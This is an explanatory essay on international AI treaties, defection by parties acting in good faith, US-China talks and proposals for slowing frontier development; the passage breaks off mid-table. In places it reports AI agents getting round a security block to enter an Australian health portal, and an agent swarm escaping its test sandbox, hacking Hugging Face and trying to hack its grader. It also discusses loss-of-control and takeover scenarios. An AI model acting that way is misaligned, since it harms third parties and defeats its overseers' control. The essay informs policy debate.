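# International agreements on advanced AI, and the problem of parties that defect in good faith

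## What a treaty on advanced AI would ask, and what it means to defect in good faith

An international agreement on advanced AI would commit states, and through them the companies in their territory, to shared rules for building the most capable AI systems. The rules could cover how large the systems may be, how fast they may be developed, who monitors the work, and whether anyone may build them at all. As of December 2026 no such treaty exists, though researchers have drafted texts, and scientists, company leaders, campaigners and some governments have called for a treaty or something milder. Any agreement would face states that sign and then cheat. It would also face parties that want it to work but still break it or stay outside, some because they fear that rivals are cheating and others because they sincerely think the world is safer if they go ahead with development.

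### The technology, and why one country's project worries the rest

Advanced AI covers systems at or beyond the level of today's strongest models, including systems that could do AI research themselves. A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable models of its time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, though draft treaties differ in their wording. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) requires only better than human performance "in most or all domains". A system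 that outdid everyone at science and programming but did poorly at tasks involving physical space would meet Miotti's definition but not the other.

Developers train a model by having computers work through vast numbers of examples and adjust the model's internal values, called weights, until its outputs improve. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run models, and engineers measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it involves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, that the largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to a summary on the law blog Inside Privacy. Drafters like to regulate compute because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Scher and colleagues would forbid new runs above 10²⁴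 FLOP, about a hundredth of the size of the largest 2025 runs.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing a growing share of the work of building its successors, which speeds up progress. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years after AI takes over AI research. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic were more guarded in a June 2026 post quoted by the newspaper Dawn. "We are not there yet," they wrote, adding that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. They worry that people may lose control of systems that build their own successors, a concern that also appears in 6abc's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*. Faster progress is also a problem for an agreement because it shrinks the response window, the time between detecting a breach and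 the moment when nobody can undo it.

Loss of control is the main reason to think that dangerous AI built in one country threatens every other. Bengio and colleagues use the term for a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Software crosses borders easily, and so would the consequences of a system that nobody could switch off. Misuse can also cross borders, since a person with a capable model can attack a foreign power grid or work on a pathogen that infects people everywhere. Scher and colleagues go much further, arguing that AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity would plausibly cause human extinction. They acknowledge that experts differ. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

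If the danger is global, restraint by only the cautious countries achieves little. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. These are rough guesses, and they don't settle how far frontier AI was from superintelligence at the time, but they explain why drafters want every country to join.

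### From a conversation to a treaty

Governments and companies can deal with one another on AI at several levels of commitment. A conversation obliges nobody to do anything. A voluntary pledge is a party's promise about its own conduct, which it can usually revise alone. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and most risk management in the industry remained voluntary. A political declaration is a joint statement by governments that carries political weight but not the force of law. The governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England issued one, recognising that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI".

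The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the standard rulebook on the subject, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever the document is called. The line between a treaty and a pledge is not always clear, because a state can also bind itself by a declaration it makes alone, as the International Court of Justice held in a 1974 case about nuclear tests (Salmon 2011, *1969 Vienna Convention*).

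A state that signed one of the existing drafts would have to forbid training above a compute limit, report where large stocks of chips are held, and open them to inspection. These duties would fall on the state, and companies would be bound only through domestic law. But under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own law to justify failing to perform a treaty. If its parliament refused to pass the necessary statute, the state would still be in breach.

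### What good faith means in law

Article 26 makes a treaty in force binding on its parties and requires them to perform it in good faith. This rule is called *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept". Good faith requires more than following the treaty's wording. In a 1997 judgment between Hungary and Slovakia, which Salmon quotes, the International Court of Justice held that a treaty's purpose and the parties' intentions should prevail over "its literal application".

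Miotti's draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, a fairly precise kind of computer arithmetic. Training can also run on coarser 8-bit arithmetic, which Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate what training runs cost. A state could therefore train an enormous model in 8-bit arithmetic, declare zero FLOP, and comply with the letter of the text. It would still be in breach under the Court's test, because the cap is meant to limit how powerful models get.

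The convention also governs how a state gets out:

- A state may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the text has no exit clause there is usually no right to leave, and where such a right is implied the state must give at least twelve months' notice.
- A material breach, meaning an unlawful repudiation or the violation of an essential provision, can entitle others to suspend their own performance. In a treaty where one party's breach "radically changes the position of every party", any of the others may do so for itself. A cap on AI training is plausibly a treaty of that sort.
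- A fundamental change of circumstances releases a state only if nobody foresaw it, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and if the change radically transforms what it still has to do.

A state that invokes breach or changed circumstances must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. Each of these ways out of a treaty requires the parties' consent, a clause that allows withdrawal, or a fact such as a breach. A state's fear that another may be cheating does not qualify, and neither does new confidence in its own engineers. The waiting periods are also long compared with a feedback loop that might take only months.

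### Parties that defect and mean well

Defection is breaking, leaving or refusing a cooperative agreement that others keep or would keep. This is broader than breach, because a state that withdraws lawfully, with full notice, has also defected. Good-faith defection is defection by a party that wants the agreement's purpose achieved. "Good faith" here means sincerity, as in everyday use, so a party can defect in good faith and still breach its legal duty under Article 26.

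Suppose that twenty states sign a treaty forbidding training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP.

Arland wants the cap to hold. Its satellites photograph a huge windowless building under construction in a rival's desert, with its own power station. The building is an aluminium smelter, but the inspectors are still waiting for permission to visit, and Arland fears that it is for training AI. Arland secretly begins a training run above the cap to avoid falling behind. Arland is the fearful party, and seeing inside the smelter would have been enough to prevent the run.

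Belmark, the convinced party, trains above the cap because its scientists believe they have found a safer way to build powerful models, and its government concludes that the world will be better off with a careful developer in the lead. It has no particular suspicion that others are cheating, so proof of their compliance would not persuade it to stop and might even encourage it. It would comply again only if it changed its mind about the risks or about its own competence.

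Corvia trains a model to just under the compute cap and then uses as much compute again to refine it. Its lawyers read "training run" as the initial training only, but its neighbours count all the compute and see a breach. Such a dispute is plausible because Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. Since the disagreement is over what the terms mean, a clearer text or a ruling that Corvia accepts would settle it. If Corvia asked for a ruling and then ignored it, its neighbours would have reason to doubt that its reading was sincere.

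Drusa hides the chips it plans to use, then signs the treaty so that the others will slow down. This is a bad-faith violation, a term that covers both signing with the intention of cheating and cheating later for private advantage. Drusa will respond to the likelihood of being caught and the size of the penalty, not to reassurance.

Estavia never signed the treaty and openly trains models above the cap. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent, so Estavia has not violated the treaty, however dangerous its model may be. It may still have any of the motives above. If it stayed out because it feared that the signatories would cheat, it has defected in good faith in the strategic sense.

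Real parties mix these motives. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. Outsiders also have trouble telling the motives apart, because Arland's secret run and Drusa's look the same in satellite images. Stated reasons don't settle the question either. Salmon observes that states normally honour their treaties, and that when they try to repudiate one, they always claim that some precondition of the duty has lapsed. In 1870 Russia renounced the Black Sea terms of the 1856 Treaty of Paris, citing violations by the other parties and a change of circumstances, reasons that either a fearful party or a cheat could have given. The other powers protested, gave Russia what it wanted, and had everyone sign a protocol affirming that no power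 may free itself from a treaty without the others' consent.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Much of the fear is that one actor will gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. A government that believes the first superintelligence would confer such a lead has a strong reason to race, since losing could mean permanent subjection. The same belief is also a reason to sign a treaty, because a government unsure of winning may prefer that nobody build superintelligence. Its choice depends a good deal on whether it trusts the others to stop.

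Whether AI could deliver that kind of lead is disputed. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not give any state either a perfect defence or a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, so even a state with a massive economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe, and may attack first if they think a rival is about to gain a disarming capability, even if that capability is a technical fantasy. If Fearon is right, his argument would still calm the race only once the governments concerned accepted it.

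### Calls for restraint since 2023

The public campaign for an agreed stop began with an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. They wanted a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The request was narrower than its reputation. As the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained, it left other AI research and existing products alone. Developers carried on, and Miotti complained later that year that companies were still building ever more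 powerful systems. Other calls and meetings followed:

- May 2023: hundreds of prominent figures signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- November 2023: governments met at Bletchley Park, and Miotti published a draft treaty.
- May 2024 and February 2025: further summits took place in Seoul and Paris.
- 22 October 2025: public figures called for a prohibition on superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported.
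- November 2025: Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement.
- February 2026: India hosted the next summit.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic called for a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.
- 28 July 2026: employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development, with 1,134 signatories that day according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) and over 1,200 by the next, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
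- September 2026: OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favoured voluntary steps to slow down as well as binding rules, Fortune (2026) reported.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the second part of a plan for pacing frontier development.

### Five positions

People who take the danger seriously fall into roughly five camps on what to do about it. The first wants governments to build contacts and a common understanding of the risks before anyone negotiates limits. The second wants the leading developers and their governments to agree to slow down together, with each able to check on the others. The third wants a treaty that forbids superintelligence everywhere until there is good reason to think that people can build it safely. The fourth puts more trust in staying ahead of rivals, or in threatening to disrupt their projects, than in agreements with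 them. The fifth wants several states to own or govern the building of advanced AI together, so that none of them has to fear what another is building alone.

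## The case for talking first, and how far talks have gone

People who want talks before commitments argue that governments are not ready to write a treaty on advanced AI, because they have not agreed what danger it would guard against or whom to call when something goes wrong. Thomas Greminger, the diplomat who runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that rivals can start talks without sharing a world view. He says that no responsible country wants a catastrophe, and that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get them talking.

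### What talks can supply

Even if American and Chinese officials both privately believe that advanced AI could escape human control, their countries may still race, because each can see the other's public warnings as a ploy to slow it down. They lack common knowledge, which exists when both sides know something, know that the other knows it, and know that this is mutual. A joint public statement creates common knowledge, which two secret briefings cannot do. A government that knows its rival also fears the technology has one less reason to expect cheating, though the statement doesn't prove that anyone will keep a promise.

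Governments can also use talks to agree on warning signs in advance. If two of them agree that a model copying itself onto outside servers is a warning sign, the one whose company built the model will find it harder to dismiss the event as a glitch. Engineers who meet can find out that they use words differently. The dispute over Corvia's training run arose because the neighbours counted compute that Corvia's lawyers left out. Two technical teams could have discovered this difference in an afternoon, before anyone signed.

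An incident channel is a fixed line for telling the other side that an AI system has done something it should not have. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gathering Australian medical data ran into a security block, found a way round it and got into a data portal of Australia's health and welfare institute. OpenAI noticed only in August and told the Australians on 10 September, according to 卢 (2026), in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, a report for Chinese state television on a possible turning point between the two AI powers. This delay occurred between friendly countries. Had the portal belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have spent weeks guessing whether a company's software had got in on its own or an intelligence agency had sent it. 卢 also relays a CNN story that American forces prepared to board a merchant ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo as nuclear material. An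 officer caught the mistake just in time.

### What Chinese and Western scientists have agreed

The most specific texts so far come from researchers. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The participants published a statement in English and Chinese, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They asked governments to register models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. They also wanted red lines. Any system that crossed one would have to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies.

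The group drew the lines in Beijing in 2024. Gardels reports in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that they prohibit developing AI that can autonomously replicate, improve itself, seek power or deceive its creators, and AI that enables people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Turning these prohibitions into law would take work. For example, if a company's models write most of the code for their successor and an engineer approves each batch, whether the models are improving themselves autonomously depends on how much of the code the engineer understands and how often they reject it.

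A third meeting, in Venice, discussed what to do before a model crosses a line. The scientists proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be getting close to that line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the probability of harm is low. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. The group also wanted an international body to bring national safety authorities together, and independent funds for research on safety and verification that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

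The conveners had no authority to commit a government to any of this. But people on both sides of the rivalry have signed a list of specific dangers, which diplomats could use as a starting point.

### The United Nations, and a deadline for red lines

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state. The panel's 40 experts summarise the research each year without prescribing policy. Governments can discuss the research at the dialogue, and the chairs write up the discussion. Neither body covers military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, voted against.

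The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. It includes the many countries that have no frontier developer and no place at a summit between Washington and Beijing, which is useful because a worldwide limit on training would eventually need their signatures too. However, its chairs' summary binds nobody. The UN is also about to lose a prominent advocate of AI rules, as António Guterres is stepping down after a decade as secretary-general. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls this a critical moment for global AI governance.

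Greminger describes international efforts so far as "mostly disjointed and reactive". He favours a proposal from the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk. States would agree on how to define extreme risks, on minimum safeguards and on how to respond together, without heavier regulation.

In September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly, more than 200 public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to have enforcement working by then. In early December 2026, no such agreement existed. The United States and China had not got beyond general talk of guardrails, and Britain was proposing to start on shared principles in 2027, so governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. They have had a candidate list of red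 lines since the Beijing meeting, but they lack a group of states willing to sign one and pay for its enforcement.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first agreed to hold an AI dialogue after their leaders met in San Francisco in November 2023, and officials held the first session in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this commitment in its written account of the meeting. When Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, the two governments again agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

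Trump's public position has been mixed. In September, before his next meeting with Xi, he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", but conceded that "we can put guardrails" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). When they met at the White House on 24 September, Xi urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*).

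Accounts given within a fortnight disagree about what came out of that summit, including whether a channel for communicating about AI incidents was still to be discussed, agreed or already running. 卢 reports that the leaders agreed to set up the channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports that the channel was agreed, and adds that, according to the White House, the leaders settled on the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". But the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, saw "no specific new AI developments", and Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, writes that the two sides had only agreed to discuss the channel. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, a think tank, told Chinese television that he understood the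 channel was already running.

Days later, Trump turned down appeals to cooperate with China on safety while announcing a voluntary accord with six American technology companies, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October. An incident channel could survive that refusal, because phoning a rival after an accident takes less trust than doing safety work together. Agreeing on warning signs seems harder, because each side would have to tell the other something about what its models can do.

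Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third summit of the year. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article also notes that the United States had tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the summit. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

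Bessent's version goes well beyond the 2024 commitment, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also much vaguer, because an officer who approves two hundred computer-generated targets in a minute is still involved in the decision. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, did not find it in any written statement released after the talks. China's account of the meeting was more general. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that it described the two countries keeping AI "always under human control".

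In the 1974 nuclear tests case, the International Court of Justice held France to its leaders' public statements only because it found that France had meant to be bound. A Treasury secretary's televised description of someone else's conversation is unlikely to show such an intention. If a Chinese or American commander handed targeting over to software next year, the other government could complain of bad faith but would have no text to cite.

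### China's proposals and the Manchester Compact

China has proposed its own plans for global AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI that remains under human control and for discussions at the UN about an international governing institution. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely seat. These plans link safety to access to the technology. An American official could read them as a demand to drop the chip controls, and a Chinese official could reply that a country has little reason to slow down alongside a rival that is trying to hold it back.

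On 30 November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use it to obtain a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place to try, since both the United States and China belong to it and its membership is small enough for bargaining. But it works by consensus and its statements are political, so the compact would probably be a declaration like the one made at Bletchley. Disclosure deserves the most attention, because a duty to report incidents within a fixed number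 of days would have changed what happened in the Australian case, whereas a general endorsement of human oversight would not.

### Letting publics decide

The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks the wrong people are holding the talks. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Landemore (2026) compares the AI race to a hunt in which the hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and will do so after losing trust in the others. The stag stands for a pace of development slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the temporary lead that one company or country gets by continuing to race.

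On this view, the parties need assurance more than coercion, and assurance requires verification and a witness they all believe. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access to their systems similar to what employees have. But the companies engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to rely on their findings. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

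The global assembly's members would be chosen by lottery. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) cites four European panels of 200 citizens each as a precedent for governing AI this way, and proposes that a global assembly work alongside local ones. Organisers of such bodies usually draw names at random and then adjust the draw until the members resemble the population in age, sex, region and education. If 1,000 members matched the world's population, roughly 170 would come from China and 40 from the United States. That imbalance is awkward for a body meant to reassure both countries, and American officials might also doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely.

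*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an August 2026 essay by Landemore, proposes starting with a consultation through the big companies' chatbots, which could reach hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft global constitution for AI within months. Live online deliberation would test and enrich the draft. National and local assemblies, with referendums where possible, would then feed into a final global assembly, with the UN as its natural convener. That assembly could ratify, amend or replace the text. The result would bind states only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but a government that violated it would damage its reputation, and one that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies. Landemore concedes that many of the declaration's signatories violate it daily. She also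 worries about using chatbots for the consultation. The Economist compared 25 frontier models with survey answers from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's.

Citizens' assemblies on AI have worked on a small scale. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 citizens met in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI aims to make this kind of deliberation part of the UN's Global Dialogue.

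DemNext, an organisation that itself promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that global ones tend to produce recommendations too broad to implement. It cites a global climate assembly whose declaration consisted of seven one-sentence statements, one of which was that the Paris Agreement "is humanity's best chance". A government could not use a similar statement about AI to decide whether it may approve a particular training run. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests giving citizens the narrower job of setting limits on emergency action in advance, so that officials could respond to an incident quickly without deciding for themselves how far they may go.

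That job looks feasible. The larger job of acting as a witness between rival powers would still depend on inspectors, because a thousand citizens cannot tell Arland whether the windowless building in the desert is a smelter. They might, however, make Arland's government more reluctant to announce that it was leaving the treaty.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026, and a majority in each wanted AI to move more slowly or thought it was moving too fast.

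| Poll (2026) | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | Companies should slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Companies should slow down or stop | 77% | not published | not published |
| AP-NORC, September | Developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, October | Advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

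Poll results depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac and CBS polled within days of each other and offered similar choices, but their results differ by 22 points. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", which sounds more reasonable than simply stopping, and 30% chose to stop altogether, compared with 12% in the CBS poll. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% supported pausing AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place.

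An American president who wanted to negotiate a slower pace would therefore have public support, including from many Republican voters. It is unclear whether that support would last, because none of the five questions Hendrix compares mentions China or any other country, so respondents didn't have to weigh a slowdown against the chance that a rival would carry on. The polls covered only Americans, so they provide no evidence about opinion in China. They also provide little evidence about how strongly people would object if their own government broke an agreement.

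### Whether talk takes the place of action

Critics of talking first can point to much in the record since 2023. Washington and Beijing agreed three times to hold an AI dialogue, in 2023, May 2026 and September 2026, but the chronology in 卢 lists only one session, in Geneva. Over the same period, developers went from building chatbots to building agents that break into other organisations' servers. Britain is a clearer case of talk delaying legislation. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

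Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, also complains that under voluntary pledges, whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead. She compares these pledges to corporate promises on the environment, arguing that companies replaced the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer only after the Montreal Protocol set a date for phasing them out.

But the ozone story also supports talking first. Two years before the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments signed a framework convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The convention gave negotiators shared evidence and a standing forum, which they used to write the Protocol's limits.

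Nuclear history is the more common precedent. Scientists from East and West began meeting in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, and Gardels credits their conferences with influencing the treaties that banned all but underground nuclear tests, limited the spread of nuclear weapons and restricted missile defences, as well as the bans on biological and chemical weapons. Between 1957 and the first of those treaties in 1963, the American stockpile grew from about 5,500 warheads to about 28,000, so the talks did not obviously slow the build-up while they were helping to prepare for a treaty. The superpowers' leaders gained a sense of urgency only with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when they nearly went to war because they had no quick way to communicate.

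If AI research speeds up as much as some developers expect, governments may not have six years, and waiting for an AI equivalent of the missile crisis would be reckless. That favours starting with the practical parts of a dialogue, such as a hotline. American and Soviet delegates signed the memorandum creating the hotline between Moscow and Washington in June 1963, and it was working by August.

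## The case for an agreed slowdown

Supporters of an agreed slowdown want developers to keep building more capable AI, but only as fast as researchers can learn to control it. They think a developer that slows down alone mostly loses its place to a rival, so developers, and eventually their governments, have to agree on the pace. In 2026 the best-known advocates of this position were people who built frontier models professionally.

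### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, has 1,171 names on its website. They include senior leaders such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories ask the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of AI that does AI research.

They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating such research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Society may need more time, but each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". If one company held back a model for three months to study it, customers could move to a competitor, and the same dangerous capability would still arrive at about the same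 date. In a personal comment beside the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI says no actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

The signatories want the means of slowing down to exist, but they don't ask anyone to slow down. They leave open who would use those means, when, and how far development should slow. They propose no limit on compute and ask nothing of their own employers. This probably helps explain why the list of signatories is so long, since a researcher who wants a slowdown today and one who hopes never to need it can both sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

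### Why now and not in 2023

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the employees in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for developers to slow how fast they improve their models. In January he had still considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*).

Amodei gives two reasons for the change. The first is recursive self-improvement, which he says has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer. The second is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. During a cybersecurity test, a swarm of its AI agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was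 hurt and the damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. ("Misaligned" means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend.)

He still thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. If a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, he believes they could use it to reduce the risk greatly. They would work on interpretability,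 the study of what happens inside a model, while companies tightened their security and day-to-day operations. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants the technology used.

His argument about 2023 is fairly convincing for laboratory research but less so for institutions. Governments could have spent 2023 training inspectors, settling the competition law and working out how to count chips, none of which required a model capable of deception. The plan Amodei published in September 2026 depends on all three.

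### Outsiders with staff badges

In the first step of the plan, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei's example is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other developers.

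Any promise about pace needs outside verification. If a company says it will wait a month before using a new model in its own research, nobody outside can tell whether it has, but an evaluator who can read the internal logs might. Anthropic already publishes risk reports of hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

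Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But those supervisors answer to a regulator with legal powers, while a company can withdraw access from an evaluator it has invited in. He therefore calls on governments to require the same access at every frontier developer.

### A common pace among democracies

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The fullest account of this step and the next is in a Chinese translation from Radio France Internationale, which 阿波罗新闻网 reposted as *他存心置北京于死地* (2026). Amodei would prefer regulation that covers every American frontier company, including those that refuse to cooperate. Because legislation is slow, he also wants the companies to start on their own. Competition law is an obstacle, since rivals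 who agree to release products more slowly look a lot like a cartel. He suggests that the government mediate, or grant limited waivers for certain safety discussions.

The most time the democracies can gain this way is the length of their lead, however they spread the slowdown. Suppose the American developers are twelve months ahead of China's, which was roughly Trump's estimate that week, and drop to half speed while the Chinese carry on as before. The gap shrinks by half a month every month, so the Chinese draw level after two years. In that time the Americans do one year's work, so they reach any given capability up to a year later than they otherwise would. If they drop to quarter speed instead, the Chinese catch up after sixteen months, by which time the Americans have done four months' work, so the delay is again twelve months.

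An extra year would use up all of Trump's estimated lead, and two years would require China's cooperation or a longer lead. This calculation assumes that the followers' speed doesn't depend on the leader's, but followers copy, so slowing the leader would slow them somewhat too.

To extend the American lead, Amodei asks Washington to deny China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of data centres abroad. He also wants to protect model weights from theft and stop unauthorised distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs. He believes these measures, if enforced well, would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

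*The limits of a coalition of democracies*, an essay from the Toda Peace Institute, replies to an earlier proposal by Amodei. It argues that risks on the scale he describes call for governance beyond any single coalition. It recommends starting a UN General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI and giving a body with wider legitimacy the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

### Why the agreement with China is hardest

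The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei's worry is a plain case of fear of defection. If the United States sharply restricted its own AI because it trusted China to do the same, and China cheated, China might gain enough power to dominate the world. He expects Beijing to have the same worry about Washington. He concludes that an agreement must either have ironclad verification or be so limited that a breach would not threaten anyone's survival. He ranks four possible agreements from easiest to hardest:

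| Agreement | Amodei's estimate of its chances | What helps or hinders it |
|---|---|---|
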